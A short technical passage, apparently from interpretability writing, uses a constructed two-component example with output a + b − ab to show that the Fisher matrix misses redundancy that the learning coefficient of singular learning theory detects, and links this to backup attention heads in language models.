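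The Fisher matrix can miss something that singular theory detects. Suppose two components contribute a and b to an output a + b − ab, the correct output is 1, and training ends at a = b = 1. Removing either component leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Near the trained values the loss is u²v², where u = a − 1 and v = b − 1. At those values the curvature is zero in every direction, and the learning coefficient λ is 0 for each component alone but 1/2 for the pair. This example is constructed, but language models do contain heads that take over when another head fails.
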